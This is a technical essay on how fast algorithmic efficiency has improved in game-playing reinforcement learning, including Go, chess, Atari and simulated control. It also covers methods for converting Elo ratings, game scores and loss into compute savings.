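Hernandez and Brown recognized that a short burst is weak evidence of a long trend. They argued, however, that further progress could be quite slow and the games would still overtake image recognition. Go would need "a modest" threefold gain over five years, and Dota 2 a fivefold gain. Multiplying these by the savings already achieved gives

Go: 8 × 3 = 24

Dota 2: 5 × 5 = 25

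The savings in Go and Dota 2 are both close to the 25-fold saving in image recognition between 2012 and 2018. The periods compared for Go and image recognition are both six years, so a further threefold gain would bring Go roughly level. Dota 2 would have had only a little over five years. Image recognition efficiency, doubling every 16 months, improves about 15-fold in that time, so even a further threefold gain would be enough for Dota 2 to match it.

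The required threefold gain over five years is modest, since it means efficiency doubles only about every 38 months. But the argument still assumes that some progress continues. If efficiency in Go had stayed the same for the next five years, the eightfold saving would have averaged out to a doubling time of 24 months over the whole period. For Dota 2, the doubling time would have been about 27 months. Both are slower than the 16 months in image recognition, so the two original comparisons are compatible with efficiency improving either faster or slower in games than in image recognition over the long run.

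### Chess and Go over several decades

Records of the strength of game-playing programs go back much further. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for MIRI, compiled ratings and tournament results for chess and Go, along with data from five other areas. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, where a stone is the unit of the head start given to a weaker player. In the areas where Grace could separate the effects of software and hardware, she estimated that software contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. She thought their contributions were roughly equal for chess and Go.

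She estimated how much strength a program gains when its computer doubles in speed, and attributed the remaining improvement to software. The estimates for chess vary widely. Older experiments suggested that a program needed six times the speed to look one move deeper, and that the extra depth was worth about 200 points, or 77 points per doubling of speed. Chess forums suggested 60 points per doubling, and a change of computers by a Swedish rating list suggested between 0 and 30. If computers double in speed every two years, a gain of 60 points per doubling accounts for 30 of the 50 points gained each year and leaves 20 for software. A gain of 77 leaves 11, and a gain of 30 leaves 35.

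Direct comparisons confirm that chess software improved. On equivalent hardware, a 2006 version of the program Rybka was about 200 points weaker than a later version. But almost all the progress in chess after 2006 came in a single jump, so Grace doubted that recent rates would apply over longer periods. She also warned that her estimates in general were probably optimistic, because researchers are more likely to measure and report on problems where progress is fast.

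Another possible bias comes from how much hardware the programs used. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), which covers chess, Go and three other fields, found that designers spent more on hardware, so their computing power grew faster than hardware improved. If an analysis adjusts only for faster chips, the strength a program gains from a larger machine looks like better software. Grace knew that Go programs often ran on more powerful machines in important competitions, but her data didn't always show which machines they used.

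If software contributed as much to playing strength as hardware did, software progress was equivalent to doubling the computer's speed about every two years. If it contributed half as much, the doubling time was about four years. Both are far slower than the 4-month doubling time for AlphaZero, but Grace's rates concern the compute a program uses to choose its moves, while Hernandez and Brown's concern the compute used to train it. Most of the programs in Grace's data relied on search and on rules that people had written, so they had no long training run whose compute researchers could have tracked. Even Stockfish, the leading chess program of 2016, judged positions using features designed by experts, with weights set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

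AlphaZero moved much of the computation from play into training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million and didn't lose a game. AlphaZero used more computation per position, so this wasn't a 900-fold saving in compute. Its more selective search was possible only because of a large training run, which a measure of compute during play leaves out.

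The record of playing strength is easier to extend with later results than the record of training compute. Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, rates the best program on the Swedish list in July 2020 at 3558. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 50 to 70% of the progress in chess from 2013 to 2021 to algorithms. This is a somewhat larger share than Grace's, but it also concerns programs during play. For training compute in Go, the obvious next system to compare is KataGo, an open-source program from 2019 that used general improvements and techniques specific to Go.

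## How fast has efficiency improved on Atari and simulated control tasks?

On Atari, Dorner found that the number of frames needed to reach a given score halved every 10 to 18 months. For simulated robots, the halving time ranged from about 4 to 24 months, depending on the task. Later agents have improved at roughly the same rate on Atari, although most recent work uses fewer games and far fewer frames. But the agents that need the fewest frames often use far more computation per frame, so a large reduction in frames can bring little or no reduction in total compute.

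### Frames needed to match an older agent

Dorner took the data from training curves in published papers, which show how an agent's score rises with the number of frames, and didn't train any agents. On Atari, the score is the median human-normalized score across the standard set of 57 games. Dorner used the scores of four older agents as targets: DQN and three of its descendants, Double DQN (DDQN), Dueling DQN and C51.

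For each target score, Dorner read off how many frames each of 13 agents had used when its curve first reached that score. Dorner then fitted an exponential trend to the lowest frame count achieved by each publication date. The table gives the resulting doubling times in months, along with three alternative fits.

| Target score | Main fit | Records only | Continuous, to November 2019 | Continuous, to August 2020 |
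|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

The main fit gives the headline figures of 11, 10, 15 and 18 months. The continuous fits weight every stretch of time equally. The four methods' estimates differ by at most four months for DQN's score, but they range from 1.2 to 42.6 months for C51's score because the record changed only once in three years. The 18-month figure, the slow end of Dorner's range, is therefore based on very little evidence.

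The best sample efficiency that Dorner found on the full set of games dates from 2018, so the trend describes 2015 to 2018 better than the two years before the study. Adding nine months without progress to the continuous fit for DQN's score lengthened the doubling time from 10.4 to 12.2 months.

Dorner also found that the best median score doubled every 23 months with a fixed budget of 200 million frames per game, and every 12 months with no limit on frames. Dorner takes this difference as a sign that roughly half of the progress in scores came from using more frames. The largest number of frames used per game doubled about every seven months, so researchers were increasing the number of frames they used faster than algorithms were reducing the number needed.

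### Problems with published curves

Scores fluctuate during training, so a lucky fluctuation can lower the number of frames counted before a curve first reaches the target. Dorner also had to estimate some values from coarse plots. Most curves never reached the maximum score that the agent's designers reported. This shortfall was unusually large for DQN, which may make later agents look better by comparison.

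Early researchers also had little reason to train on fewer frames, because simulators could easily generate more and researchers mostly competed on final scores. Retuning Rainbow improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold, which suggests that other early agents could also have learned from fewer frames. If researchers paid more attention to sample efficiency over time, that shift explains part of the trend. Dorner thinks this probably happened, but points out that a large effect would have put the earliest agents far above the trend line, and they aren't.

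Other gaps in the data could have hidden some progress. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, scored 731% with 200 million frames in 2019. Dorner couldn't find its training curve, so left it out of the fit.

### Simulated robots

In the control tasks, an agent moves a simulated body, such as a one-legged hopper or a two-legged "cheetah". The agent receives the simulator's internal state in one group of tasks and has to work from images in the other, which is harder. Dorner used the same method as on Atari, but with separate targets for each task.

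| Input | Tasks | Range of doubling times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | 5 | 5 to 24 months | 11 months |
| Pixels | 4 | 4 to 9 months | 5 months |

The doubling time for efficiency can differ a lot between two target scores on the same task, so a single figure for "control" would hide most of the variation. For the hopper, learning from simulator state, the doubling time was 24 months at a score of 1,000 but 8 months at 3,000. For the cheetah, learning from pixels, it was 3.7 months at a score of 400 but 9.2 months at 800.

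The pixel results are also the least robust. They cover only about two years, because the benchmark dates from 2018, and many designers of the later algorithms were explicitly trying to save samples. A trend this steep can't last long, because if it continued, agents would soon need only a single sample to learn to walk.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested the agent EfficientZero on three simple control tasks, using pixels and 100,000 steps. It scored 813, 952 and 942 out of a possible 1,000, while a standard agent with direct access to the simulator's state scored 835, 746 and 746. On these tasks, at least, learning from pixels was no longer much of a handicap. Some of the fast progress from pixels may therefore have been a one-time gain from catching up with learning from state.

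### Atari results since 2020

Researchers now often measure sample efficiency on Atari 100K, a benchmark with 26 games and a budget of 100,000 steps per game. Each step covers four frames, so the budget is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DQN's budget of 200 million frames was 500 times as large. Because Atari 100K fixes the budget, a higher score on it extends Dorner's series only if the new agent matches an older agent that used more frames.

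EfficientZero comes close to matching DQN with far fewer frames. It reached a median score of 109% and a mean of 194% on the 26 games with 400,000 frames. Ye and colleagues report that DQN reached a median of about 96% and a mean of 220% on the same games with 200 million frames. If these results count as equal, sample efficiency improved 500-fold in 81 months, a doubling time of 9 months. That is slightly faster than Dorner's range, but the comparison covers fewer than half of the Atari games.

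The BBF agent from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) continues the series better. Tested on 55 games, nearly the full set, it roughly matched DQN after two hours of play. Performance here is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores, instead of the median.

The size of the saving is less clear, because *Bigger, Better, Faster* gives two figures. The main text compares BBF's two hours with 256 hours for DQN, a 128-fold saving, while a caption states that DQN used 500 times as much data. These figures imply that efficiency doubled every 14 or 11 months, respectively. Both could be right if DQN improved little after its first 256 hours. In that case, the 500-fold figure partly reflects how long DQN's designers chose to train it, a problem that also affects the AlexNet comparison.

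Comparing BBF with Rainbow, a stronger agent than DQN, avoids DQN's weaknesses as a baseline. BBF needed one million steps to match the score that Rainbow reached after 20 million. Rainbow appeared in October 2017, so a 20-fold saving by May 2023 gives a doubling time of 15 to 16 months. All three estimates for BBF fall within Dorner's range of 10 to 18 months, which is good evidence that sample efficiency kept improving after the pause Dorner found.

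Efficiency improved much faster on a harder target, beating the human reference score in all 57 games. DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to do this in 2020, but it needed 78 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced an agent called MEME that did it with 390 million. That 200-fold reduction in two and a half years means efficiency doubled about every 4 months.

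The slowest game determines that figure, and Agent57's designers had prioritized generality over saving frames. The median saving across the 57 games was smaller, at 35-fold, which gives a doubling time of about 6 months. The smallest was ninefold, which gives between 9 and 10 months. MEME therefore shows rapid progress in reducing the frames needed for a new capability, but it doesn't continue Dorner's series, which tracks the median score and is insensitive to the hardest games.

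MEME's results with 200 million frames suggest slower progress at that budget. Its median score was 848%, against 1,006% for a version of MuZero and 1,077% for Muesli, another DeepMind agent from 2021. If the 2019 MuZero score of 731% had doubled every 23 months, the best median would have been about 2,000% by the time MEME appeared. MEME had a different aim, though, and it beat the human score in 54 games at this budget, compared with 52 for Muesli and 49 for MuZero.

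Recent papers don't offer a clear new point for the series. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) lists *EfficientZero V2* (2024) as the best result on Atari 100K, but compares only agents that don't look ahead with a tree search. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) presents another agent without tree search, which scores a median of 71% and a mean of 157%. These scores beat those of the similar agents in its comparison but fall short of EfficientZero's from four years earlier.

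Results from 2026 are just as hard to fit into one trend. The agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) beat EfficientZero's 809 in Alien with a score of 1,183, but scored only 17 in Breakout, far below its 414. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five BBF networks into an agent called MeanQ-BBF, which scored 96%. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) claim the best results among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, but only on ten especially hard games.

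| Agent | Date | Games | Frames per game | Human-normalized score | Reported training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 26 | 200 million | median 96%, mean 220% | 9.5 days |
| EfficientZero | November 2021 | 26 | 400,000 | median 109%, mean 194% | 4 GPUs and about 512 CPU cores for 8.5 hours |
| MEME | September 2022 | 57 | 200 million | median 848%, mean 3,305% | – |
| BBF | May 2023 | 26 | 400,000 | interquartile mean above 100% | half of one A100 GPU for 10 hours |
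| DyMoDreamer | September 2025 | 26 | 400,000 | median 71%, mean 157% | – |
| MeanQ-BBF | 2026 | 26 | 400,000 | interquartile mean 96% | 8.1 times BBF's at the same update rate |

### Saving frames by spending compute

An agent's replay ratio is the number of times it updates its network per step in the game, and a higher ratio means it reuses its stored frames more. DQN and Rainbow had a replay ratio of 0.25, or one update every four steps. BBF's main version has a ratio of 8, 32 times as high. An update takes as much computation with old frames as with new ones, so saving frames this way requires more computation per frame. The retuned Rainbow, for example, used 32 times the compute per sample.

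BBF shows the trade-off between sample efficiency and compute efficiency within a single algorithm. With a replay ratio of 8 updates per step, it roughly matched DQN after 100,000 steps, or 800,000 updates. With a ratio of 2, according to *Bigger, Better, Faster*, it matched DQN's final performance in under 200,000 steps, or fewer than 400,000 updates. The lower ratio required up to twice as much experience but cut the number of updates by at least half.

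A rough count suggests that BBF saved little or no compute relative to DQN. DQN's 200 million frames correspond to 50 million steps and 12.5 million updates:

12.5 million / 800,000 ≈ 16

BBF therefore made only about 16 times fewer updates, despite using 500 times fewer frames. But every layer of its network is four times as wide as in the standard version, which multiplies the operations in most layers by about 16. If the standard version needs about as much compute per update as DQN's network, and the batches are the same size, the larger network cancels all the compute saved by making fewer updates.

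Compute efficiency on Atari improved too. Most of the agents in Dorner's series were versions of DQN with networks of the same size, and Rainbow kept DQN's replay ratio, so the agents that used fewer frames usually used less compute as well. The exceptions came mainly after researchers began to design agents for very small budgets of frames.

MeanQ-BBF, a recent example of how much compute further gains can take, averages the predictions of five networks, each the size of BBF's. Feigenbaum and colleagues found that, at a replay ratio of 2, this raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96% but took about 8.1 times as much compute. A single network of similar total size did worse than BBF, scoring 72% with 14 times the compute. Updating BBF more often may be a more efficient use of compute, since it scores above 100% at a replay ratio of 8, which requires only four times as many updates as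 a ratio of 2. However, that result comes from different runs, and Feigenbaum and colleagues expect more frequent updates to help MeanQ-BBF too.

Compute can also fall while the number of frames stays fixed. EfficientZero used about 34 GPU-hours and hundreds of CPU cores per game. BBF reached a similar score with the same 400,000 frames, using about 5 GPU-hours and a single CPU core. Dorner's measure would show no progress from EfficientZero to BBF. GPU-hours also depend on hardware and software, so they don't isolate algorithmic progress either.

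Dorner's rates would be comparable with the 16-month doubling time in image recognition if compute per frame had stayed constant. It did stay roughly constant in the DQN family up to 2018, but clearly not in BBF. Where designers saved frames by using more compute on each one, compute efficiency must have doubled more slowly than sample efficiency.

### Do results with little data carry over to larger budgets?

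Combining the older results at 200 million frames with the newer ones at 400,000 creates another problem, because the best method may depend on the number of training frames. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, a paper from the AI conference AAAI, Korkmaz (2026) argues that many researchers compared their new methods with the wrong agents because they assumed that the strongest agents at 200 million frames would also be the strongest at 400,000.

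Korkmaz trained seven members of the DQN family at both budgets. Agents such as C51 and IQN, which predict the distribution of future rewards instead of only the average, are among the strongest with plenty of data. With 400,000 frames, however, the simpler Dueling DQN had a median score of 23%, compared with 9% for C51 and 5% for IQN. C51's mean score was slightly higher than Dueling DQN's, at 31% against 29%, so Dueling DQN's lead over C51 depends on using the median rather than the mean.

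The theoretical argument uses regret, the total reward an agent loses over K episodes by not playing perfectly. For a simplified class of linear models, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret in the worst case is

regret ≈ H × (d√K + √d × I × K)

Here H is the length of an episode, d is the number of features in the model, and I measures the error that remains because the model can't represent the task exactly. A larger model has a higher d, so it takes longer to learn, but it usually has a lower I. The learning term grows with √K, while the remaining-error term grows with K and so eventually becomes the larger of the two.

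Suppose a small model has d = 20 and I = 0.05, while a large one has d = 100 and I = 0.005. After 10,000 episodes, the regret divided by H is about 4,200 for the small model and 10,500 for the large one. After a million episodes, the ranking has reversed, with about 244,000 for the small model and 150,000 for the large one. Korkmaz's theorem proves that such reversals can occur, but it doesn't show how often they occur among deep networks, so the experiments are still needed.

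Comparing a new method with a weak baseline can make progress look faster than it was. DrQ, which adds image augmentation to Dueling DQN, appeared to score 82% higher than a version of Rainbow tuned for small amounts of training data. Korkmaz found that DrQ scored only 11% higher than plain Dueling DQN. A later reproduction of DrQ got lower scores, and Dueling DQN scored 15% higher than those. Most of DrQ's apparent gain therefore came from the choice of baseline.

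Korkmaz also objects to the choice of the 26 games, because the benchmark's creators chose games on which their own method or Rainbow did well. Kapturowski and colleagues similarly worry that a tight budget encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easy. Even within the 26, EfficientZero scored only 97 points in Private Eye, which requires a lot of exploration, compared with 69,571 for the human reference.

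*Bigger, Better, Faster* also tests BBF on 29 games outside the benchmark, which were harder for both BBF and DQN. BBF with 400,000 frames still roughly matched DQN with 500 times as many, and most of BBF's design choices helped even more on these games than on the original 26. The choice of games therefore doesn't seem to explain BBF's advantage over DQN, although it may well have affected other comparisons.

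Korkmaz's evidence mostly concerns methods that do well with a lot of data and badly with little, but some methods that have an advantage with little data also lose it as data increases. The agent SR-SPR beat its predecessor SPR at 100,000 steps, but its lead had disappeared by a million. BBF stayed ahead of both, though a million steps is still only 4 million frames. Ye and colleagues likewise found that one of EfficientZero's three main changes to MuZero was unnecessary when data was plentiful.

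Dorner's method compares the frames needed to reach one fixed score, so it doesn't require rankings to stay the same. But if learning curves cross, the size of the reduction in frames depends on the target score. A 500-fold reduction at DQN's level is therefore no reason to expect a similar reduction at scores near 1,000%, which the best agents reach only with hundreds of times more data than Atari 100K allows.

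## Can Elo points, game scores and loss be converted to one scale?

Researchers can convert Elo points, game scores and loss into the same unit by calculating how much more compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one. This requires knowing how the older method's performance rises with compute, which researchers have measured for several board games, a few video games and language models. The conversion becomes unreliable near the limit of performance, where a small improvement can correspond to a very large difference in compute. It also can't make the rates for Go, Atari and image recognition fully comparable, because the result still depends on the level of performance and on whether researchers count training compute, frames or computation during play.

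### Reading a saving off two curves

The compute saving is the horizontal gap between the old and new methods' curves of performance against compute. If the old method needs 80 units to reach a given level of performance and the new one needs 20, the saving is fourfold.

Each curve should show the best performance a method can achieve at each compute budget, which usually means training networks of several sizes. Neumann and Gros (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* for AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game. They found that reaching a given strength took the least compute when training stopped long before the network had finished improving. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero runs instead ended with long periods of little progress. If the results for these small games carried over to Go, networks up to 100 times larger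 would have played better for the same training compute. They may not carry over, because Go is a much larger game and DeepMind used a different type of network. Still, the eightfold reduction in compute for Go comes from comparing two particular runs, and neither necessarily shows the best performance its method could reach with that compute.

The compute saving doesn't depend on the units on the vertical axis. Suppose we replace every score, including the target, with its square, its logarithm or any other function that always rises when the score rises. The scores stay in the same order, so the same runs reach the target. Each method therefore needs as much compute as before, and the ratio between the two amounts doesn't change. This also holds for measures like loss, where lower is better and a run reaches the target when its value is at or below it.

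The size of a gain at a fixed compute budget depends on the units. If a new agent scores 200 where an old one scored 100 with the same compute, the score has doubled, but its square has quadrupled and its base-10 logarithm has risen by only 15%.

The best Atari score at 200 million frames doubled in 23 months, but this is not an efficiency rate, because it depends on the scale used for the score. The doubling time would be 11.5 months if researchers reported the square of the score and 46 months if they reported the square root. Dorner's doubling times for sample efficiency would stay the same in both cases. There can also be progress on one measure and none on the other. The agent LASER scored well at 200 million frames, but its score had risen unusually steadily throughout training, and at the lower scores Dorner used as targets, it was no more sample-efficient than earlier agents.

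The argument about units applies only to the final number that summarizes a run. Squaring each game's score before averaging across games may change which agent ranks first.

### Converting Elo points

In the Elo system, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score for A is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64%. Only the difference between ratings matters, so the zero point is arbitrary and it makes no sense to say that a program's rating has doubled. Jones, for example, sets perfect play to zero, which gives nearly every agent a negative rating.

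To convert points into compute, we need to know how many points the program gains each time its compute doubles:

compute factor = 2^(Elo gain / Elo points per doubling)

Suppose a new version of a program is 100 Elo points stronger than the old one. If the old version gains 70 points per doubling of compute, it would need 2.7 times as much compute to catch up. If it gains only 35, it would need 7.2 times as much. Halving the gain per doubling squares the compute multiplier, so even a moderate error in the gain changes the result a lot.

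The old and new versions may also gain points at different rates. If the old version gains 35 points per doubling of compute and the new one gains 70, the old version needs 7.2 times as much compute to match the new one's strength. But the new version can match the old one's strength with only 2.7 times less compute. Both figures are correct, but they measure the saving at different levels of play.

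Draws can reduce the Elo points gained per doubling of compute as programs become stronger. Suppose a program plays 100 games against a copy of itself with half the compute. If it wins 20 and draws 80, it scores 60%, which is a lead of 70 points. If stronger play makes draws more common, so that it wins 10 and draws 90, it scores 55%, which is a lead of only 35 points.

Extra compute adds no Elo points once a program plays perfectly. In Neumann and Gros's experiments with networks of different sizes, ratings in Connect Four rose steadily until the agents were within 10 points of a perfect player, then levelled off. Jones also found a flat stretch at the bottom of the curve, where agents with very little training compute played no better than random. The formula works only on the rising part between these flat stretches.

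Ratings also depend on the pool of players. The Elo system assumes that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Jones points out that ratings would be meaningless in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where this assumption fails. Neumann and Gros warn that even in ordinary games, ratings can mislead if everyone in the pool uses the same few strategies. To check for this in Connect Four, they created opponents of many strengths by adding different amounts of randomness to a perfect player's moves. When they rated their agents only on games against these opponents, ratings rose with network size at almost the same rate as before. This check isn't possible in most games because they have no perfect player.

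A player pool that only spreads ratings out doesn't change the compute factor. If every gap between players is twice as wide, the Elo gain and the Elo points per doubling of compute are both twice as large. This holds only if both numbers come from the same pool and the same playing conditions.

### Stockfish

Chess has unusually good data for this conversion. The developers of Stockfish estimate how many Elo points each new version gains and how many points a faster computer is worth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, combined the two to estimate how Stockfish's efficiency improved between 2013 and 2024, as part of a study of the returns to research. Their formula is

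efficiency factor = exp(Elo gain / 143)

A gain of 99 points therefore counts as a doubling of efficiency. On this measure, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year. The doubling time is about 15 months if that rate is continuous, or 19 months if it compounds once a year. Both are close to the 16 months for image classifiers and far longer than the 4 months for Go.

Progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions. The series counts only the time Stockfish needs to choose its moves, so it leaves out the compute used to train that network.

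The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that doubling the speed adds 99 points at every level of play. If it adds fewer at higher levels, perhaps because draws are more common, recent Elo gains represent larger savings than the series shows. The doubling time is proportional to the points per doubling, so using 60 points, one of the estimates Grace collected for earlier chess programs, would reduce it to between 9 and 12 months. But that estimate comes from different programs and opponents, so we can't simply substitute it into the Stockfish calculation.

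### Scaling laws for board games

In reinforcement learning, the missing number is usually how many points a program gains when its training compute doubles. Jones measured this for Hex by training about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training and had each pair play 1,024 games.

On the rising part of the curve, the best rating increased by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, or 150 points per doubling. This rate was the same for every board size, although each additional row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that such a predictable relationship lets developers work out in advance how much compute a given strength requires.

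Jones also offers the simpler rule that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. That win rate corresponds to a lead of only 120 points, whereas a lead of 150 points means winning about 70% of games. Neumann and Gros point out this mismatch, but it has little effect here. A 100-point gain is equivalent to 1.6 times the compute at 150 points per doubling and 1.8 times at 120.

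Neumann and Gros found a much lower rate in Connect Four and Pentago. They describe it using playing strength, a quantity from which the Elo rating follows:

Elo rating = 400 × log10(playing strength)

If the rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, playing strength is proportional to compute raised to a fixed power. The power was 0.55 in both games, so doubling compute adds

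400 × 0.55 × log10(2) ≈ 66 points

An agent with twice its opponent's compute would then have an expected score of only 59%. Neumann and Gros don't know why agents gain more than twice as many points per doubling in Hex. They suggest the cause could be the games themselves, or that Jones made his networks both deeper and wider while they varied only the width. Draws may contribute too, since Connect Four allows them and Hex doesn't. Whatever the reason, the same learning algorithm can gain points at very different rates in different games, so we can't use the rate for Hex to convert a gain in Go.

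The earlier comparison of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero gives a rough rate for Go. AlphaZero's full run took about 1.8 times the compute it needed to match AlphaGo Zero, and the extra training added about 70 Elo points. That is about 83 points per doubling of compute, between the rates for Hex and Connect Four. However, this rate comes from the end of a single run, where the network size and training schedule could have slowed progress.

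### Games without an opponent

The only measure of performance in many video games is a score, which may rise unevenly with skill. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) explain that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. The score could therefore double with only a small improvement in play.

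One solution is to measure performance in compute. Researchers train a family of models of different sizes and record the least compute any of them needs to reach each score. An agent's "intrinsic performance" is the least compute this family would need to match its score. If the family needs 10^17 FLOP to reach a score of 15 and a new method needs 2 × 10^16, the new method uses one-fifth as much compute. This difference is the horizontal distance between the two methods' curves when score is plotted against compute, and measuring it doesn't require the score to follow any particular formula.

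However, intrinsic performance is undefined for scores that the old family never reached. To extrapolate, researchers need a measure that improves predictably with compute, which Hilton and colleagues call a natural performance metric. They found one for CoinRun, a game in which an agent scores 10 if it collects a coin and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio of failures to successes is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.40 in the easy version of the game and 0.48 in the hard version.

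This makes it possible to convert a small change in score. If an agent's average rises from 9 to 9.5, the ratio of failures to successes falls from 0.111 to 0.053. In the easy version, the increase in compute needed is

(0.111 / 0.053)^(1 / 0.40) ≈ 6.5

In the hard version, it is about 4.7. A rise of less than 6% in the score can therefore match a large saving in compute.

Hilton and colleagues measured performance in a one-against-one version of Dota 2 with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. Ratings improved predictably with compute at first but fell below the trend at the high end, perhaps because the models were approaching the best play their design allowed. Using the early trend to convert a high-end rating gain into compute would underestimate the compute saved.

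Elo ratings can also work in single-player games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,024 fixed versions of a game and counted each version as a match, won by the agent with the higher score. The size of the lead doesn't matter, so rescaling the scores with any increasing function leaves the ratings unchanged, though it can change the average score.

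The DeepMind team fitted a straight line to the ratings of agents trained with 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP. The rating rose by 73 points per doubling of compute in StarPilot and by 67 in Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. At 10^18 FLOP, the line's predictions were within 45 points of the actual ratings, while predictions of the average score were much worse. At 10^19 FLOP, the agents' ratings were about 80 points lower than predicted in both games. The line had predicted those ratings for agents trained with 2.2 or 2.3 times less compute.

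An error of that size is acceptable when measuring a 50-fold saving, but not a two- or threefold one. The ratings also describe only the agents in the test. Zheng and colleagues caution that the ratings may be less informative where the score itself has a practical meaning.

| Game | Compute counted | Elo points per doubling | Compute equivalent of a 100-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training | 150 | 1.6× |
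| Chess (Stockfish) | Play | 99 | 2.0× |
| StarPilot | Training | 73 | 2.6× |
| Craftax | Training | 67 | 2.8× |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training | 66 | 2.8× |

### Human-normalized scores

On Atari, researchers rescale each game's score before combining games:

human-normalized score = 100% × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

Within one game, measuring scores relative to a human player's only changes the units, so it can't affect how many fewer frames a newer agent needs to match an older agent's score. But a different human reference would change a target such as 100% of the human score. If the reference player had practised for 200 hours instead of two, agents would probably have needed more frames to reach "human level" in many games.

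When researchers combine scores from several games, the choice of human reference can change which agent is ahead. In the table's invented example, the only change is a new human reference that beats random play by twice as much in Game 2.

| Agent | Human reference | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 40% | 100% | 200% | 100% |
| B | Original | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
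| A | Stronger in Game 2 | 40% | 50% | 200% | 50% |
| B | Stronger in Game 2 | 90% | 45% | 90% | 90% |

If we rank an agent's scores in 57 games from worst to best, the median is the 29th score. The agent could score nothing in its 28 worst games without lowering its median. The median can therefore improve without any progress on the hardest games, which Dorner notes is why some researchers began to aim for human-level play in every game.

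The mean human-normalized score includes every game but gives the most weight to those where agents far exceed the human reference. A large gain in one of these games can raise the mean more than progress in many harder games. With 200 million frames, MEME's mean was nearly four times its median.

Whether one algorithm has matched another with fewer frames can depend on whether their scores are compared by median or mean. On the 26 games of Atari 100K, EfficientZero used 500 times fewer frames than DQN and had a higher median score but a lower mean. It had therefore matched DQN by the median but not yet by the mean, so a reduction in frames can be calculated only from the median.

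### Loss

Language models have the most regular relationship between performance and compute. As Hilton and colleagues summarize earlier work, loss follows a power law plus a constant. In terms of training compute C, that is

L = E + A / C^α

E is again the irreducible part of the loss, which exists because even a perfect model can't predict text with certainty. To lower the loss from L₁ to L₂ without changing the method, the developer has to multiply compute by

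((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

The result is very sensitive to E, which researchers have to estimate. Suppose α is 0.15 and a new method lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 with the same compute. To reach 1.9, the old method would need about 4 times as much compute if E is 1.5, 15 times as much if E is 1.7, and about 100 times as much if E is 1.8. A different estimate of E would usually come with a different estimate of α, which could offset some of the change. The result is most sensitive to E for the best models, because their loss is closest to E.

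Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If a model's total loss over a passage is 600, its loss per token is 2.4 when the tokenizer produces 250 tokens but 3.0 when it produces 200. The second figure is higher only because each token covers more text. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this difference.

The choice of test text is harder to correct for. Some kinds of text are easier to predict, so E differs between collections, and a loss of 2.0 on one doesn't mean the same performance as 2.0 on another. A model also does better on text that resembles its training data, so a lower loss on Wikipedia could come from training on more encyclopedia articles, with no change in the algorithm.

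Loss isn't always a good substitute for other measures of performance. Neumann and Gros created a test set of positions with a program that plays perfectly, and measured their agents' loss in predicting the right moves and results. This loss was a poor guide to how playing strength improved with scale. Two measures are sure to give the same compute saving only if one always improves when the other does, so for these agents, a saving based on loss could differ from one based on Elo.

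### The level of performance and the resource

Even with an accurate conversion, the compute saved can vary with the level of performance. Dorner's doubling times for Atari depend on the target score, and there is no obvious way to decide which Atari score is as difficult as AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. Erdil and colleagues note that an improvement may save more compute in large applications than in small ones, and that efficiency can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad one in the same field.

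In Craftax, changing the amount of compute can even reverse which network size does better. Zheng and colleagues found that a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, worse at 3 × 10^14, and better again at 10^15. They suspect that this happened because the agents were switching skills. The agents first learned to fight enemies, then to enter a dungeon, which earned more points, and largely stopped fighting. During this switch, the smaller network benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute.

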